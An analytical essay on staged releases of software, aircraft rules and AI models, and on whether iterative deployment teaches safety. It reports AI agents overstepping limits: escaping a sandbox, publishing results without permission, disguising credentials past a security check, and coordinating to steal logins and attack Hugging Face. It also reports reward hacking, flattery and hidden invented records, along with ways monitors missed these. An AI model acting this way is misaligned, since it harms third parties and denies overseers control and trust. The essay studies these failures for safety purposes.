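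CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update at 05:27 UTC on 19 July 2024, 78 minutes after releasing it. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, or less than 1% of the total, by Microsoft's estimate. Many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

Withdrawing the file didn't repair the computers that already had it. They crashed each time they started, usually before they could download a correction. Somebody had to start each one in a recovery mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they also had to type a 48-digit key, and some companies had stored those keys on servers that had crashed as well. CrowdStrike said about 97% of its Windows installations were running again on 25 July, six days later.

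The fault appeared almost immediately on nearly every computer that loaded the file, so a canary group of 1,000 computers would have been more than enough to detect it. But a crashed computer can't report an error, so a stopping rule that counted only error reports might have missed the fault. The rule would also have to count computers that stopped reporting.

CrowdStrike later corrected the checker, made Falcon verify the number of items, and began sending these files out in stages, starting with its own machines and a small group of customers. It also gave customers more control over when they receive the files. Customers who wait are safer from a bad file but go longer without protection against new attacks.

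### Twin-engine flights over the ocean

Aviation has a much slower kind of staged release, in which regulators widen the use of an aircraft only after airlines show that it has worked safely. From 1953 the FAA generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time, on one engine, of an airport where they could land, because piston engines failed often. Jet engines were far more reliable, but the rule still forced twins to take long detours on ocean crossings, which favoured aircraft with three or four engines.

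In 1985 the FAA began to relax the limit in steps, under rules known as ETOPS (extended-range twin-engine operations). TWA began flying Boeing 767s across the Atlantic that year.

| Year | Maximum time from an airport | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 120 minutes | At most about 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours; usually a year's experience by the airline with that aircraft and engine |
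| 1988 | 180 minutes | At most about 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours; a year's experience at 120 minutes |
| 2011 | 330 minutes, for the Boeing 777 | At most about 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours; two years' ETOPS experience, including one at 240 minutes |

Regulators counted engine shutdowns because waiting for crashes to accumulate would have been unacceptable. Under the guidance of the 1980s, an aircraft and engine combination normally needed about 250,000 engine-hours in service worldwide before approval. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, that produces about 12 shutdowns, enough to estimate the rate roughly and study the causes.

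Engineers can also use the shutdown rate to estimate the danger at the next step. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, a ten-hour flight with two engines has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of losing one. The chance that the other then fails during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000. If the failures are independent, both engines fail on about one flight in 40 million.

Engine failures aren't always independent. In August 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 flying from Toronto to Lisbon lost both engines over the Atlantic. Mechanics had fitted mismatched parts to one engine, causing a fuel leak, and the crew then fed the leak with fuel from the other side. The pilots glided to the Azores, and all 306 people on board survived. The ETOPS rules, which govern twin-engine flights far from airports, are meant to prevent such shared failures, for instance by discouraging airlines from having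 one mechanic do the same work on both engines during one visit.

Testing replaced some of the wait for in-service experience when the Boeing 777 entered service in 1995. Boeing had flown it on a thousand test flights that simulated airline service, and the FAA allowed it from the start to fly routes up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport. European regulators at first allowed only 120 minutes because they wanted experience in service.

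A similar scheme for AI agents might limit how long they could work without a person checking them, and extend that limit as the measured rate of unauthorized actions fell. But an agent would go through several models in a year. Regulators would have to decide how much evidence about the old model counts for its replacement, as aviation regulators did when they accepted tests for the 777.

### Who gets a new AI model first?

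AI developers have staged releases by limiting the model's size, who could use it, or what it would do.

| Model | First access | How long the limit lasted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | Everyone could download the smallest version; selected researchers could study larger ones | Nine months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Selected organizations, mainly for defending software | About two months, until a model of the same class went public |
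| GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | A small group of partners | A few weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Selected customers, then paying users; full hacking abilities for a small group of testers | Days for most customers; the hacking limits remained |

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August 2019 and the full model that November, and asked outside researchers to study the risks in the meantime. In a survey that OpenAI ran with Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 for the next largest version. OpenAI reported that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

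OpenAI did not control how long it could delay public access to the full GPT-2 model. In August 2019 two recent graduates published their own copy of it, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. If OpenAI had found serious misuse, it could have stopped the next release, but it could not have withdrawn the versions already published, because their weights were public.

Anthropic said in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses to release to the public. Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to large technology companies and to groups that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. On 9 June it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with more safeguards.

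Anthropic limited Mythos to a short list of customers, but an unauthorized group gained access on the day the company announced the model, according to Tech Trenches, a blog by a programmer who is critical of the company. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is openly hostile to Anthropic, says the group had organized on the chat service Discord.

OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 at the American government's request. It told the government which partners were taking part in the preview and continued testing while the preview ran. Before the preview, it had used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and it promised to reproduce and fix any that people reported.

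OpenAI chose the partners for this preview because they were trustworthy, not at random, so the preview was not a canary release. The partners' use could hardly show how criminals would use the model. But they could use it to repair their own systems, and OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them in real attacks.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its highest level of hacking risk. Its phased rollout began on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Customers soon had access to the model, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI can loosen this limit for one group at a time and tighten it again, which was never possible with GPT-2. Its Daybreak programme gives approved defenders wider access. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has similar limits,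 according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades*.

Restricting what the public version can do protects people only while the filters work. Ordinary users still get the model within days and run into its other faults themselves.

### Anthropic's three delays

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced several delays at Anthropic. In September he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve AI's abilities more slowly so that work on its risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

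Three of the delays apply at different stages of a model's life. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Some headlines wrongly described it as a delay to a release.

- **Release.** Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models (the most advanced ones) until it improves the filters that detect misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's finding that they were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.
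- **Training.** It moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment (how well it follows its developers' intentions). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January.
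- **Use in research.** For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt.

Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one new model while testing it further. Such limits matter because OpenAI's agents caused their damage before release.

Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Fourteen days may be too short, since OpenAI took about eight weeks to recognise what its agents were doing before the Hugging Face intrusion and nearly as long to find the Medicare breach. A 60-day wait would have been long enough to discover both if staff had spent it searching the records.

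The waits also slow AI progress by less than their length suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants a much longer slowdown:

| Measure | Estimated delay to AI that fully automates AI research |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months |

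The model estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is probably small because other research continues; Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* notes that Anthropic is still running smaller experiments. All of these estimates are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but the gap between six weeks and three days shows that a company can keep improving its methods while one large training run is stopped.

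Anthropic may gain more from the six weeks than the forecast implies. The company is moving over 100 more technical staff to safety and security work, and it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Protecting its model weights from theft would be worthwhile even if the pause barely slows the field.

### Can anyone check?

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The essay does not say that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of which jobs used the new model. Anthropic also decides which research is forbidden and which is exempt as safety work, and the two can be hard to separate because better methods for monitoring a model may also help train the next one.

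There is some outside evidence for the pretraining delay. Anthropic told investors in its 26 October share prospectus that it had postponed training a new model for more than a month, and a company that lies in a prospectus risks being sued. Because the filing came before November, it also weakens the claim that the delay was a new step that month. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, so investors seem not to have expected the delay to cost the company much, though index funds were also due to buy the stock that day.

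Outside evaluators could do the checking. Anthropic has given what it calls "employee-like access" to METR, the biological-risk group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that AI companies have not fully delivered such access because they want to protect their trade secrets. An evaluator would need much less access to check the 14 days, only the date training finished and the computer logs of every job that used the model afterwards. Similarly, the FAA needed only engine-hours and shutdowns to judge an airline's twin-engine planes.

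Amodei concedes that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

### What rivals did meanwhile

Anthropic's competitors kept releasing models. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates the model's ability to speed up AI research as "High". Amodei's waiting period is meant to restrain this ability. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models and resumed it after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October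 and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's gains the day before Amodei's essay.

Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organizations on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement, so customers had new models while the company held back later ones.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders published a proposal to limit how capable AI may become relative to people. It relies on standards agreed between companies and, as Tech Trenches notes, sets no threshold, timetable or enforcement body. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That closeness also limits how long any one of them is likely to wait. If a harm takes a year to appear, a company that waits alone for the evidence will fall several models behind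 while the public uses its rivals' models.

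## Can developers learn safety by releasing early if some failures are irreversible?

Some evidence about a system's safety comes only from wide use, so a company that delays a release also delays that evidence. OpenAI uses this argument to defend iterative deployment, its policy of releasing successive AI systems to the public partly to learn from their use. The aviation industry learned in a similar way, but after every crash there were still investigators and engineers who could apply the lesson to other aircraft. Critics of iterative deployment think an AI failure could be so severe that nobody would be left to learn from it.

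### The case for releasing early

The main statements of the argument are OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, and OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that is generally smarter than people. The argument has five premises:

- **Tests and theory miss things.** Real use exposes faults and kinds of misuse that developers didn't foresee.
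- **Progress is continuous.** AGI will be one point in a series of ever more useful systems, so developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe.
- **Mistakes cost less now.** Releasing weaker systems first leaves fewer situations in which developers have only one chance to get something right.
- **Society adapts better to small steps.** People and governments need time to see what AI does and to write rules for it.
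- **Holding systems back makes the later step larger.** If development continues in private, the public eventually meets several years of progress at once.

OpenAI implies the last premise, that holding models back leads to larger jumps, when it calls a gradual transition better than a sudden one. The premise is true only if a company releases models less often. Suppose a developer improves its models steadily and releases one every three months. If it holds each model for six months before release, the public still gets three months of progress at each step. If it releases one model a year, each step is four times as large. A fixed waiting period therefore doesn't make the steps larger, though it means the company's own staff use models six months ahead of anything the public has seen.

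In a 2025 statement, OpenAI said it held back GPT-2 in 2019 because it then expected AGI to arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, its former policy lead, accused the company of rewriting this history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He considers GPT-2's staged release an early example of learning step by step, and objects that the statement favours release unless somebody can prove danger. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* adds that learning by release suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. This gives the company a reason to find the argument convincing, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

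OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might offer it only to trusted users, or keep it private and release things it had invented.

### The first-try argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, make the opposing case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that people can recover from mistakes only until an AI system is able to defeat humanity. After that, they say, a system with the wrong goals could kill everyone, so developers' methods have to work on the first system that powerful. They compare this with launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repair.

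They doubt that lessons from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. A system that has no chance of taking power can't show what it would do if it had one. A stronger system may also find strategies that nobody has needed to guard against, or recognise that it has to behave well in tests to be released.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to Yudkowsky's earlier version of the argument. He agrees that developers must succeed on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn useful things beforehand because he expects many of the same problems to appear in weaker systems, where researchers can study them.

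OpenAI's claim that abilities grow gradually supports Christiano, but gradual growth in ability can still produce a sudden change in what goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was supposed to post its results only inside the company. It also had instructions to publish them, but its isolated test environment prevented this. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one kept trying, and after an hour it found a weakness and published the results. A small increase in persistence may have been enough for it to escape.

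A simple model shows what both sides need to be true. Suppose the first release has a chance $r_0$ of causing an irreversible failure. Growing ability raises that chance by a share $g$ with each release, and lessons from earlier releases lower it by a share $\ell$. After $k$ further releases the chance is

$$r_k = r_0\,\big((1+g)(1-\ell)\big)^k$$

If $r_0$ is 1 in 1,000 and $g$ is 20%, the chance of at least one irreversible failure in 20 releases depends heavily on how much the lessons help:

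| Risk that lessons remove at each release | Chance of an irreversible failure in 20 releases |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 10% | 4.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% |

With these numbers, the risk falls from one release to the next only if lessons remove more than a sixth of it each time. Developers can estimate $\ell$ for small failures by counting them, but they can't do this for irreversible failures, because none has happened. Yudkowsky and Soares would put $\ell$ near zero for irreversible failures, however well developers learn to prevent flattery or factual errors. Christiano would put it higher.

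### The race and the bystanders

Early release can also speed up competition, which leaves developers less time between models to apply what they learn. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red". By the end of March 2023, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had all launched chatbots. OpenAI had listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the dangers that could make it change its plans for continuous deployment.

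The usual defence of early release is that someone else would have released first. Anthropic's experience partly supports this, since its restraint delayed the race by a few months at most. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, draws a different conclusion. It recognises that careful companies lose ground to their rivals and proposes that developers show adequate safeguards before crossing each agreed level of capability. This would require proof before release, which is much closer to what OpenAI's critics want.

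Early release also exposes people who never agreed to take part. Unlike patients in a drug trial, Hugging Face and the Australian government did not consent to helping OpenAI learn about its agents. Altman told a Politico podcast on 5 October that the world should accept some bad outcomes in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to decide how widely to use it, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Thế giới nên chấp nhận những điều tồi tệ của AI*, a Vietnamese report. He excluded truly catastrophic risks, such as a serious loss of control. That position works only if a developer can tell beforehand which kind of risk it is taking.

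Another argument for early release, made in OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety*, is that people who have used AI themselves can take a fuller part in decisions about it. This is an advantage over secret development. But users can't accept the risks of early release on behalf of everyone else.

### Did the small failures resemble the serious one?

The Hugging Face intrusion is the best available test of whether lessons transfer, because smaller failures of several kinds came before it. Many involved reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the early example of an agent in a boat-racing game that kept hitting the same targets for points and never finished the course. Most reward hacks are still simple shortcuts, such as finding the answers on a public website. Probing, a more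 complicated form of cheating, became more common in training before the intrusion, and agents then attacked Hugging Face while trying to pass their tests.

The agents' cooperation also started small. On 12 May one agent left a note asking others for a missing file. By July hundreds were using a message board to share stolen login details. OpenAI thinks this behaviour probably came from training in which agents were meant to work together. The intrusion therefore resembled the earlier failures in motive and method, though it was much larger and used previously unknown weaknesses in other companies' software.

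This is good evidence for Christiano's view that weaker failures give warning. It is weaker evidence that developers will heed the warning, since OpenAI had seen the notes in May. Hindsight can also mislead investigators. If they start from a disaster, they will usually find something earlier that looks like it, and they would need to know how many similar warnings led to nothing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, counts the intrusion as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Even if a court accepts that number, it would take a detailed comparison of the incidents to tell which early signs mattered.

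The intrusion was also recoverable, so it shows only that small failures can resemble a serious one, not that a serious failure would resemble a fatal one. OpenAI warns that "future incidents may not resemble this one".

Some fixes may not last either. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman expects monitoring of models' written reasoning to work less well as models do more of their computing without writing it down.

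Altman still defends the policy. On 18 November he called the incidents learning experiences and said that contact with the real world is the only known way to make AI safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), which cites The New York Times. But OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins without publicly releasing the models involved. Altman has told Fortune that the Hugging Face incident caused the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*.

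### Risk before release

The model that published its results without permission was in limited use among OpenAI's staff. It could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry. It also escaped its test environment and disguised a login credential to get past a security check. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so controls that approved one action at a time did not detect what the steps were leading to.

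OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It found that its models remembered instructions less well during long tasks, and trained this model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop the model. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and staff judged the missed ones to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited access but did not publish the catch rate or the standard it used to decide.

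OpenAI concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode does support using a new model in small, monitored steps, but it gives less support to public release, because use by a limited group of employees was enough to reveal the faults. Even this mild failure was partly irreversible. The model had published a better method for training a small language model. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cited it.

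OpenAI also didn't apply the lesson across the company in time. In its 20 July account, it dated the return to use several weeks earlier, so it probably had the new monitor before the attack on Hugging Face. But its monitors weren't watching the hacking tests that the attack came from.

Internal use reveals rare faults slowly. Suppose 5,000 employees each send a model 20 messages a day. A fault that appears once in ten million messages would take about 100 days to show up, but less than six minutes at ChatGPT's mid-2025 rate of 2.6 billion messages a day. Employees' work also differs from the public's. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that when safeguards block bad actions, staff can't see what the model would otherwise have done.

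The possible harm can be greater during internal use, because employees may give a model access to the company's code, messages and infrastructure. Rules that take effect only at release do not cover internal use before then. At the highest level of risk, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development whether or not the company plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models in internal use only "in some cases".

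OpenAI has since moved its checks earlier. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, but someone has to give the order. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents' message-board activity and forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July, days before the Hugging Face intrusion, still did not know about the message board.

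Outsiders can partly replace the missing public feedback. In November OpenAI agreed to let staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire study its internal models and training. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replies that there is no standard yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them.

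### When release teaches safety

A release is most likely to make later systems safer if its failures are visible, small, repairable and similar to the grave ones that developers want to prevent. Few failures so far meet all four conditions:

| Failure | Visible? | Small? | Repairable? | Similar to a grave failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Within days | For most users | Yes, by rollback | Partly: a model learned to please its judges |
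| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Slowly, if at all | Unknown | Only partly | Unknown |
| Internal model's escape from its test environment | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| Misuse of an open-weight model | Sometimes | Depends on the user | Not in existing copies | Possibly |

The hardest condition to judge is whether small failures are similar enough to the grave one, because nobody knows exactly what the grave failure would look like. Failures that resemble it more closely are also usually larger. OpenAI accepts that some failures are "too consequential to risk appearing in deployment" and uses other AI agents to provoke them in controlled settings. These agents change a model's task, watch what it does and adjust the next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacements for lost records without telling the user.

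Developers then need to know whether behaviour in such a setting predicts behaviour in real use. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about how they were being graded heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. That is encouraging for ordinary misbehaviour, where developers can check the prediction against what models do in use, but they can't safely run the same check on a model with a real chance of escaping human control.
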